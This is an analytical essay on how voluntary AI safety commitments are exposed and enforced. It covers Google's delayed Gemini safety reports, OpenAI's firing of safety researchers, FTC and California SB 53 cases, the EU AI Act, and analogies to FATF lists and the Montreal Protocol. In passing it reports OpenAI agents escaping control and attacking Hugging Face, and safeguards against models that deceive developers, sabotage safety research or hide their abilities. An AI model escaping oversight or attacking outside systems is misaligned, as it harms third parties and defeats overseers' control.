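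Reporters noticed the missing report within days. On 2 April a Google spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company had tested the model before release and that more safety information was "forthcoming". The next day Tulsee Doshi, Gemini's head of product, told TechCrunch that there was no report because the release was "experimental". By then Google had offered the model to all its free users, numbering hundreds of millions.

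Google published a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 16 April, 22 days after releasing the model. A model card describes how a developer built and tested a model, but this one had only a brief section on safety tests. On 28 April the company added 17 pages of results from specific evaluations, which mentioned outside testers but did not name them. The May version of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) set out the company's rule of publishing one detailed technical report for each family of models, after the family became generally available. Google published the detailed report for Gemini 2.5 in late June.

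Whether this was a breach depends on which promise is considered. *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, by the campaign group PauseAI, makes two accusations. The weaker one is that Google violated the spirit of a Seoul commitment to assess risks before deploying a model. That commitment is about when to test, and Google said it had tested in time. The other is that Google explicitly violated the commitment to explain how governments and other outsiders are involved, because when reporters asked, it would not say whether the British AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) had tested the model. Critics can also cite the White House promise, since a safety report published weeks after the public starts using a model is at least late.

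PauseAI called a protest for 30 June, and on 29 August it published an open letter from 60 British parliamentarians. The letter described Google's conduct as "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) lists the signatories' three requests: that Google treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish safety evaluations on a fixed timetable, and name the government agencies and other outsiders that test each model, with the dates of their tests.

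Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul, and that the British institute and other outsiders had tested the model. It told TIME that the others included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. It also acknowledged that it had given the British institute access only after the release on 25 March.

The publicity therefore led Google to give an answer it had withheld in April. The answer also gave critics a new complaint, because government testers who receive a model after its release cannot warn anyone beforehand. But this too is not clearly a breach of the Seoul text, which asks companies to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate".

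The sequence mostly stopped at the fourth step. The signatories could embarrass Google but had no power as individuals to penalise it, and no government is publicly known to have done so. Peter Kyle, who later became Britain's technology secretary, said during the 2024 election campaign that he would "require" leading companies to share their safety tests. TIME noted that by February 2025 Britain had reportedly delayed its plans to regulate AI in order to align more closely with the Trump administration.

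Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, said the group had concentrated on Google because its AI laboratory is in London, although it was worried about other companies too. OpenAI had also taken 22 days to publish a safety report on a research tool that February. A developer on another continent could reasonably expect less trouble for the same delay.

### What Google did afterwards

Google reported faster on its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro. It released the model in November 2025 along with the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (Google DeepMind, 2025), which The Stack linked to in its launch-day coverage. The report describes what outside testers found when they tried to get help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It does not name the testers, although the parliamentarians had asked for names. The AI blogger thezvi called the omission disappointing,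 since known testers could have confirmed Google's account.

Despite the improvement, Google DeepMind did not publish a separate safety report for every model. In July 2026, the only full safety report listed on its frontier safety page was still the one for Gemini 3 Pro, although the company had since released Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is consistent with its rule of one detailed report per model family.

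Google announced its next flagship model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September 2026 and initially gave access only to trusted cybersecurity partners, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google’s new AI model*. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described the company's approach on 13 October. The accompanying safety report has several sections on independent testing and runs to 217 pages, as thezvi noted with approval in *Gemini 4 Argon*. The two-week gap matters less when only selected partners can use the model, so this was a smaller lapse than the one in 2025, if it was a lapse at all.

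The campaign may not have caused the change, because Google had other reasons to publish more. The Future of Life Institute observed that Google DeepMind and four competitors published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. Google's new framework came out on 22 September 2025, 24 days after the letter, and the company had probably been drafting it for much longer. The letter may have encouraged Google to do something it was already planning, but nothing Google has published makes it possible to tell whether the letter had any effect.

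### What insiders know and why they keep quiet

Journalists could notice that Google's report was missing, but it would have been much harder for them to notice that a published report left out a failed test. Outsiders also may not be able to tell a hurried test from a careful one. Employees know which tests the company planned, which ones it cut short and who objected. In 2024, for example, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its internal testing of GPT-4o into a week. According to Transformer, a whistleblower told the newspaper that the company had arranged the release party before it knew whether the model was safe.

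Employees can also check promises about resources. OpenAI had promised 20% of its computing power to a team working on controlling very advanced AI. When the team's co-leader Jan Leike resigned in May 2024, he said it had been "struggling for compute", according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Hardly anyone outside the company could have known this. His complaint did not get the team more computing power. OpenAI then closed the team and said it was spreading the work across its other research.

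Many employees have agreed not to disclose confidential information or criticise their company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, said he gave up his equity so that he could criticise the company in future. The Future of Life Institute marked Meta down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which undermined an otherwise reasonable whistleblowing policy. Confidentiality also has legitimate uses, since leaked model weights or security plans could do more damage than the breach an employee wanted to expose. Reporting in confidence to a public authority might avoid some of this conflict.

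If a developer lets outside evaluators test a model before release or inspect records it would never publish, they can compare what they find with what the company told the public. But they see only what the developer shows them, and it can decline to invite them back. Graham Steele, a former US Treasury official, told the Associated Press that evaluators inside a company or hired by it can come under undue pressure, as reported by KSL.

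This pressure can affect even an evaluator that doesn't care about its fees. Suppose an evaluator with regular access expects to find one serious danger a year and persuade the developer to fix it. It then learns that the developer skipped a minor test. If it goes public and loses access, it may do more harm by missing serious dangers than good by exposing the minor breach. That gives it a good reason to keep quiet, and a developer that understands this can get away with a series of small breaches. Arrangements that prevent developers from withdrawing access would weaken this reason for silence.

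Researchers without a contract can test a public model, but they may worry that the developer will take legal action against them. Wang and colleagues link this worry to the low average score, 34%, for the promise to reward outsiders who report flaws. Eight companies scored zero.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI said it had parted ways with three people for mishandling sensitive information. The three, safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, published an open letter about the dispute a week later.

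Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI had brought in METR, a nonprofit evaluator, to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni, who worked with other companies on keeping AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring, believed OpenAI had fired all three researchers for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

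In their letter, the researchers said they had consulted board members and senior executives in their dealings with outsiders. They denied being the source of a news story about OpenAI's less monitorable models, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They acknowledged that Wang had opened a sensitive email, but said she had done so by accident and had told an executive.

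OpenAI disputed this account in a statement on 9 October, which Financial Express printed in full in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It said the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". According to OpenAI, a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and had uncovered a significant breach of trust beyond anything in their letter. OpenAI added that it would forgive good-faith mistakes and was completing contracts with outside safety assessors.

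Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. OpenAI has not said publicly what the further breach of trust was, and it may have legal or ethical reasons not to. The researchers have an interest in how people see their dismissal. They do not claim to have revealed a broken commitment, so even by their own account this was not a simple case of a company punishing someone for exposing a breach.

Their former colleagues still have to decide what they can safely tell an evaluator. The letter said that the firings were "chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past" (quoted in The Straits Times, *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*). This could be true even if OpenAI had good grounds for the firings, because employees who are unsure what they may disclose will say less than they are allowed to. Even an evaluator whose contract guarantees broad access to models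 and records will then learn less, because the contract can't guarantee a frank conversation with the person who ran the tests.

The researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. But thezvi points out in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that the company would have said so whether or not it meant it. Published rules would be better evidence of its sincerity, particularly if staff then relied on them to criticise the company and kept their jobs.

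### Evidence that exposure improves compliance

None of the assessments described here shows that exposure made a company keep its promises better. Wang and colleagues scored each company only once, so their scores cannot show change. They also wrote in 2025 that there was little evidence yet on how well voluntary or mandatory AI policies work. The Future of Life Institute grades companies repeatedly, but several things besides publicity change between editions, so a change in grades cannot be attributed to publicity alone.

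Research on an older index offers some indirect evidence that exposure helps campaigners publicise a problem. Since 2015 the organisation Ranking Digital Rights has scored technology and telecommunications companies on how they respect users' rights. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kogen, who read the organisation's internal documents and interviewed people from 11 companies and 14 civil society groups about the index's 2018 edition. She found that the index gave social movements clear, newsworthy information they could use in their campaigns. This finding does not show whether companies then behave better.

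The best evidence from individual cases is about whether companies publish safety documents. Google and xAI both published missing safety reports after critics complained, and Google published the report for its next major model sooner. Neither case shows that a company ran a test it would otherwise have skipped.

A better study could build on Wang and colleagues' existing scores. Researchers could choose half of the zero scores at random, publicise them widely, and rescore all of them a year later. If the publicised half improved more, exposure would be the likely cause. The researchers would have to analyse public reporting separately from the other commitments, because a company that publishes a missing report has done what it promised, while one that publishes a description of its security may only be describing protections it already had.

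## When can a public authority enforce a voluntary commitment?

A watchdog that proves a breach can embarrass a developer, but a public authority can take the developer to court if the breach is illegal. No law required developers to make these commitments, but breaking one can still be illegal. A broken promise can count as a misleading statement under consumer protection law, and a few newer statutes require developers to follow the safety policies they publish. Under either kind of law, an authority can act even if the breach has not harmed the authority itself.

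### When a broken promise counts as deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive acts in commerce. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a company must have said, omitted or done something likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. The misleading claim, omission or practice must also be material, meaning that it is likely to affect what consumers choose or do. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone lost money, which makes the law a better fit for safety promises than one that requires someone to have been harmed.

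How well it fits depends on the wording. Suppose a developer's website contains three sentences.

A company that says "Outside experts test all our models for biological risks before release" is stating a present fact. If nobody outside the company tested the latest model, the statement is false, and the FTC needs evidence only of what happened.

Suppose a company makes a specific promise on its website: "We will publish a safety report on every new model on the day we release it." If the company later breaks the promise, that alone does not make it a lie. The promise was misleading from the start if the company never meant to keep it, but that is hard to prove. It is easier to argue that, by leaving the promise on its website, the company tells each new reader that this is how it behaves now. The FTC has long brought cases of this kind against companies that broke their own privacy policies.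 Google's 2023 promise to publish safety reports had no deadline, so its 22-day delay in publishing one for Gemini 2.5 Pro would be much harder to call deceptive.

"We are committed to building AI that benefits everyone" is a vague aspiration that almost no evidence could show to be false. Lawyers call such statements puffery and assume that reasonable people do not rely on them.

The promise of "robust" internal controls in the 2026 accord falls between the last two. The Cato Institute asks which agency or document would decide whether a company's controls are robust, and whether a good audit would protect the company from legal action. It also points out that a new developer might never sign the accord, in which case there would be no promise to enforce under deception law.

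Even a clear promise might not be material, meaning likely to affect customers' decisions. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, but a developer could try to show that people who buy a coding assistant do not care whether anyone tested its ability to help make biological weapons. If so, the promise protects the public without influencing customers, and a law against misleading consumers is poorly suited to enforcing it. Section 5 also bans unfair practices, even when a company has made no promise. The FTC would have to show that the practice was likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they could not reasonably avoid and that was not outweighed by benefits.

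Penalties are slow to arrive, and an AI developer could release many models before it is fined. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement under Section 5. It usually obtains an order telling the company to stop, and can seek fines if the company violates that order. Facebook settled charges in 2011 that it had broken privacy promises to its users, and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating the resulting order.

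A company that openly withdraws a promise, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause, leaves no misleading statement for the FTC to challenge.

### The FTC's inquiry

On 30 September 2026, the day after the accord was signed, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. It had opened the inquiry that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. A senior official said the inquiry concerned alleged unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The agency declined to give further details and did not say whether it had found any violation, according to Keith's *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (2026).

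About two weeks later, the FTC sent both companies civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* describes requests for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* adds that the FTC wanted marketing materials and planned to seek testimony from top executives. Both reports draw on a single unnamed source who spoke to Axios.

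The request for marketing materials may point to a deception case, because such a case starts from what a company told its customers. But agencies often ask for far more than they use, and no resulting FTC case against either company is publicly known.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, does not depend on whether a promise misled anybody. The text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers "frontier developers", defined as those that have trained or started to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties fall on large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

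A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or evading control.

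The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the safeguards they trigger, the use of outside assessors, the protection of model weights and the risks of using models inside the company. Before or when it releases a new frontier model, the developer must also publish a report summarising its risk assessments, their results and the part outsiders played. A delay like Google's in 2025 would now be a violation if the model was large enough to be covered.

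The law lets a developer revise its framework and gives it 30 days after a material change to publish the new version with a justification. Read literally, this would allow a company to change its policy, release a model under the new version and tell the public four weeks later.

The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. That exception doesn't extend to the duty to follow the framework, so a company that sincerely misreads its own framework may have a defence for misstating its compliance, but apparently not for failing to comply.

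Only the state attorney general can sue for penalties, which depend on severity and can reach $1 million per violation. That maximum is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company with the full set of duties. Employees can go to court if a company punishes them for reporting a danger, but neither they nor the public can sue to make a developer follow its framework.

### The Midas Project's allegations

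The first public test came within weeks, when OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, in early February 2026. Its system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, described this as the first launch the company was treating as "High" capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold.

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own Preparedness Framework. The framework required safeguards for models with high cyber risk, meant to catch any that deceive their developers, sabotage safety research or hide their abilities. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before release. OpenAI replied, according to Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, that they were necessary only if high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction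 with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said that its tests and its internal safety advisers had found no such autonomy in the model.

OpenAI admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the safety report published with the model. It also had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped international rankings for completing tasks autonomously, and that the company should have clarified its rules before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and thought they were unambiguous.

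Judges often read an ambiguous contract clause against the party that wrote it. A court would have to decide whether to treat a company's unclear commitments under SB 53 the same way. Doing so would give companies a reason to write clearly, whereas accepting any plausible reading the company offered would reward ambiguity. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny any investigation.

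The same safeguard came up again in July, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that some experts doubted OpenAI had properly implemented its protections against misaligned models for large-scale internal use.

In September the Midas Project made a second set of allegations, which depend much less on interpretation. In its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May to meet the law's requirements, OpenAI said it would rate each new model from one to three for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The company then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the accompanying documents gave a rating in any category, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026).

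OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" in its compliance, that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices matched legal requirements. OpenAI had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework and rated Astra "critical" for cyber risk. But the Midas Project says that framework has no category for loss of control, so the assessments could not have covered that risk.

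In its answer, OpenAI treats the May document as a guide to its practices, but the document says the company will assign ratings. Unless the ratings exist somewhere that critics have missed, the September complaint looks considerably stronger than the February one. The fine would still be small, at most $3 million if each release counted as one violation, or $12 million if each missing rating counted separately.

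### The attorney general sues under an older law

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack and had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena by early October. His office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes this as part of a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents at the company. He sued on 16 November.

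The caption of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, so it serves much the same purpose as Section 5. According to the complaint, OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, but it left safeguards off its experimental models and missed signs that its agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. The state also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies.

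Most of this concerns statements of present fact, which are the easiest to test. The nuisance claim does not require a statement. It rests on the argument that the possible harm to businesses, institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

The choice of law may also reflect what the state can win. SB 53 provides for a civil penalty, while Bonta is asking a judge to order changes in how OpenAI works and to make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. He also wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so the total depends on how the court counts violations. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 of those incidents as violations by each of two defendants,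 the total would be $400,000. California courts have sometimes counted each person who received a misleading statement, and a million recipients would bring the total to $5 billion.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" (quoted in Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026), while Pusateri said the company had engaged constructively with the investigation. No court has ruled on these claims.

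California is a third party here because the agents broke into Hugging Face and other outside systems and the state is suing on behalf of the public. But it sued after a dramatic attack with an identifiable victim, whereas neither of the Midas Project's complaints, about missing safeguards and missing ratings, is publicly known to have led to a penalty under SB 53.

### New York and the European Union

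New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follows California's SB 53. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, rather than the 15 days SB 53 usually allows, and creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. The office could help detect violations, since an attorney general with many other duties may not read every system card.

The European Union's AI Act goes further. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents, whether or not it has promised to. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how to meet these duties, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply. OpenAI,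 Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, but the act still applies to it.

| Law | What the developer must have done | Who can bring a case | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 5 of the FTC Act | Misled consumers on a material point, or treated them unfairly | The FTC | Usually an order first, then fines for violating it |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | Engaged in an unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice | The attorney general, some local prosecutors, and private parties that lost money or property | Court orders; up to $2,500 per violation in public cases |
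| California's SB 53 | Failed to publish or follow its framework, failed to report an incident, or made a misleading statement | The attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Broken similar duties | The state attorney general | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | Broken the act's duties on general-purpose models | The European Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

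For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, 3% is $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

The Commission's powers to enforce these duties began on 2 August 2026, and it issued requests for information that month. A request is an early step and does not mean that the Commission has found a breach, but the Commission can fine a developer for ignoring it or for giving an incomplete or misleading answer. It can then evaluate the model itself, demand changes and, as a last resort, restrict the model or take it off the European market. Companies that build products on a model can file a complaint against its developer, and a panel of independent scientists can formally alert the Commission to a danger. The Commission decides whether to pursue these complaints and alerts.

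### Does liability teach companies to promise less?

If a company can be sued for breaking a promise, its lawyers will advise it to promise less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pledge to publish every safety report on release day is worth 4 to a developer in goodwill. Even a careful developer has a 10% chance of missing the date at some point, and the penalty is 50. The expected penalty of 5 exceeds the goodwill, so the developer should not make the pledge. A looser pledge to publish "as soon as practicable" might earn only 3 in goodwill, but the company could hardly ever break it. The public would lose a clear deadline, so critics could no longer show that a report was late.

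This objection applies most strongly to deception law, because a company that says nothing specific faces little legal risk under it. It seems to apply to SB 53 too. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that it was "totally up to them [the companies] to choose what the rules are".

A statute can set the minimum content of a policy, which makes liability harder to avoid. Under California's SB 53, a large developer cannot escape liability by having no framework, or by publishing one that omits outside assessment or the internal use of models. But the law requires a developer only to describe how it approaches each topic. It sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be before safeguards apply, so a company could comply with thresholds so high that no model would reach them for years.

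The European rules set a higher minimum and may already have influenced what companies promise. OpenAI's framework of May 2026 covers the same four categories that signatories to the EU code must assess, and the code also calls for risk tiers. OpenAI published these specific commitments after SB 53 had made such policies binding, which is some evidence against the objection. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI had then assigned the ratings. If California did fine the company for leaving them out, other developers might remove ratings from their own policies wherever the law allows.

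Companies may even want the law to require more. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 so that developers would have to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach a third party's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. OpenAI was under heavy criticism at the time, and a public request is easy to make. But it also had a commercial reason to want the amendment, since a law would make its competitors pay for monitoring too, while a voluntary promise would bind only OpenAI.

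The size of the penalty affects both whether developers make commitments and whether they keep them. A $1 million fine is unlikely to deter a leading developer from making a promise that helps it win customers, and equally unlikely to make it delay an important model to keep a promise.

### An official still has to act

A public authority has to choose to enforce these laws. An attorney general has limited staff and many other cases, and may have reasons to be lenient. AI companies attracted $366 billion in venture capital to California in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and helped turn the state's deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, made a deal with OpenAI that allowed it to restructure as a for-profit business. In May 2026 a coalition of more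 than 50 organisations urged him to revisit the deal, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026).

Priorities can also change with the people in charge. In December 2025 the FTC cited the Trump administration's AI policy in setting aside an order it had imposed a year earlier on Rytr, an AI writing service. By contrast, the Cato Institute worries that the 2026 accord's vagueness lets the executive punish companies with little justification.

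Elected officials also gain from acting, which corresponds to the side benefits (r) in the bystander's inequality. In a poll that CBS News cites, 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast. Suing an AI company may therefore be popular, particularly over harm that voters can picture, while a missing risk rating is a much less attractive case to bring. Fischer's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* reports that Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 for allegedly hiding ChatGPT's dangers from users. Eight more states sued in October, and the suits against the company include claims about harm to children and dangerous medical advice. A coalition of 15 states had demanded answers about the Hugging Face attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

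A company depends less on the goodwill of any one official when many officials can enforce its commitments, but this applies only under general consumer law. Florida's attorney general, for example, cannot enforce California's SB 53.

Private groups can sometimes go to court themselves. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that on 12 November 2026 four advocacy organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business under the Unfair Competition Law, seeking to halt further development. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that the companies have "no realistic plan" to prevent continued harm from their technology.

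Since voters changed this law in 2004, California has required private plaintiffs to show that they lost money or property, so most bystanders cannot sue. Advocacy groups may still be able to, because the state's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation may count the resources it diverts to fighting an unlawful practice as such a loss. If a court accepts that argument here, a group could sue without waiting for the attorney general, but it would still have to prove that the developers' conduct was unlawful, unfair or fraudulent.

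## Which arrangements have led uninvolved parties to act?

Attorneys general, customers and investors face no penalty for overlooking a missing safety report. In a few other fields, parties have responded to offences that did not directly harm them. Foreign banks have cut back business with countries that had weak laws against money laundering, governments agreed not to trade certain chemicals with countries outside a treaty, and American nuclear operators have put pressure on one another over badly run plants. The American chemical industry tried a similar scheme with much weaker enforcement, and its members did not reduce their pollution any faster than other companies.

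### Banks and the money-laundering lists

The G7 countries set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to write standards against money laundering, and later against the financing of terrorism. The standards are not legally binding, and FATF cannot fine a country or a bank. *Demystifying the Financial Action Task Force* (Zerden, 2022) describes its best-known tool, a pair of lists published three times a year. The black list names countries, such as Iran and North Korea, with the most serious failings. The grey list names countries that have promised to fix serious weaknesses, and it had 23 of them in September 2022. Before FATF lists a country, experts review the country's laws and how well they work. A country that falls short on enough points negotiates with FATF, which may list it if it makes too little progress.

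The bystanders are foreign banks. A bank in Frankfurt loses nothing when banks in Manila fail to check their customers, and FATF does not require it to withdraw from most listed countries. But its own supervisor may fine it for handling dirty money. After a listing, it has to check payments from that country more closely and can hardly claim it didn't know the risk. If the country brings in little business, it may be cheaper to stop dealing with its banks than to check them. In the bystander's inequality, the listing then raises the penalty for doing nothing (m) above the loss from acting (k).

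Julia Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, found that blacklisting led international banks to move resources away from listed countries and significantly increased the number of states with laws against financing terrorism. Her later book, reviewed by Zerden, describes how local bankers in Thailand and the Philippines pressed for the new laws because they were the first to face extra scrutiny from abroad.

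Researchers disagree about how much money listed countries lose. *The Economic Impact of FATF Grey-Listing*, a summary by the law firm White & Case, cites an analysis of data from 2010 to 2015 in which cross-border bank liabilities fell by about 16%. Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, reported that Morse's result for bank lending rested on ten countries and disappeared when they used the full sample. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, used more frequent data and did find an effect. They tried to separate the effect of publication from earlier adjustments, since banks can often see a listing coming. They found that inflows fell by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP, mostly in emerging and developing economies, and recovered only 40% to 70% of the loss after delisting.

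There is less doubt that governments change their laws. They may do so because they expect banks to leave, and that expectation can be enough even if few banks would. However, the slow recovery is a flaw because a country has less reason to reform if much of the punishment continues afterwards. None of these studies shows that listing reduces money laundering.

FATF's findings are influential partly because it has listed its members' allies. Morse counted at least eighteen official American allies on the grey list, whereas governments tend to spare allies when they impose sanctions individually. Members argue over narrow technical points, which leaves less room for favours. Politics still affects FATF's decisions, though. Zerden notes that it issued only a mild statement on Afghanistan after the Taliban took over the country's central bank.

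AI developers compete for capital and customers much as countries do, so a credible list of those that break their safety promises could in principle hurt them. The Future of Life Institute already publishes failing grades, but no regulator will fine an investor or a cloud provider for ignoring them, as a bank supervisor could fine a bank.

### Trade limits in the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 requires its members to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then common in refrigerators and spray cans. It also bars members from trading these chemicals with non-members and from importing listed products that contain them. A non-member can escape the ban without joining by showing that it meets the same limits.

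A country that kept making CFCs harmed everyone slightly, and its trading partners no more than anyone else. Those partners were therefore third parties, but the Montreal Protocol required them to respond with a trade ban. The ban cost them little because it protected their own manufacturers from competitors that had not paid for substitutes.

The economist Scott Barrett has argued that such limits can tip countries into joining. In a hypothetical case, phasing out the chemicals would cost a country 6 units a year, and it earns 0.1 units a year by selling affected goods to each of 100 other countries. If 30 of them have joined, the country loses only 3 units in trade by staying out, so it stays out. Once more than 60 have joined, it is better off joining, and its joining increases the loss for each country still outside.

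By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined the Montreal Protocol, and its members had hardly needed to use the ban on trade in ozone-depleting substances with countries outside it. South Korea, a large exporter that joined in 1992, is a common example of a country that joined because of the trade limits. But companies had also developed substitutes, and in 1990 members agreed to create a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The trade limits probably helped, but the record does not show how many countries would have joined for the money alone.

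The Montreal Protocol's trade ban was aimed at countries outside the treaty, and members have treated one another's breaches more gently. When Russia could not meet its 1996 deadline, the other members restricted its exports of ozone-depleting chemicals, while international donors helped pay to close the factories that made them. Breaches were also unusually easy to detect. In 2018, scientists measuring the atmosphere noticed that emissions of one banned CFC had risen. They later traced a large part of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

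No instrument can detect a skipped safety test remotely. However, developers need access to foreign markets, so a group of large economies could refuse models from companies that rejected outside testing. If the group included neither the United States nor China, it would give up most of the best models. This loss would be much larger than the one enforcers of the Montreal Protocol faced, because CFC importers had substitutes.

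### Nuclear operators and chemical companies

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the Three Mile Island accident. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it. Teams of INPO staff and engineers from other utilities inspect and grade each plant about every two years. INPO does not publish the grades, but it has shared them at meetings of the companies' chief executives, so executives whose plants were poorly run have had to face peers who knew their grades.

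These colleagues were not responsible for the bad plant, but they were still partly involved. Federal law requires all operators to contribute to compensation after a large accident, whoever caused it, and a second disaster might have led the government to close every reactor. Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of the institute *Hostages of Each Other*. INPO's grades also affect what a plant pays the industry's mutual insurer, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can shut a plant down.

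At the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, pressure from peers succeeded only after the regulator had acted. INPO, the industry's own oversight body, had criticised the plant for years with little result. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut it down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote a scathing letter to the directors of the company that ran the plant, and the company's top executives left.

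Emergency shutdowns at American reactors became much rarer after INPO began its work. That is encouraging but hard to interpret, because the government tightened its own rules during the same period and every operator was an INPO member, so there were no non-members for comparison.

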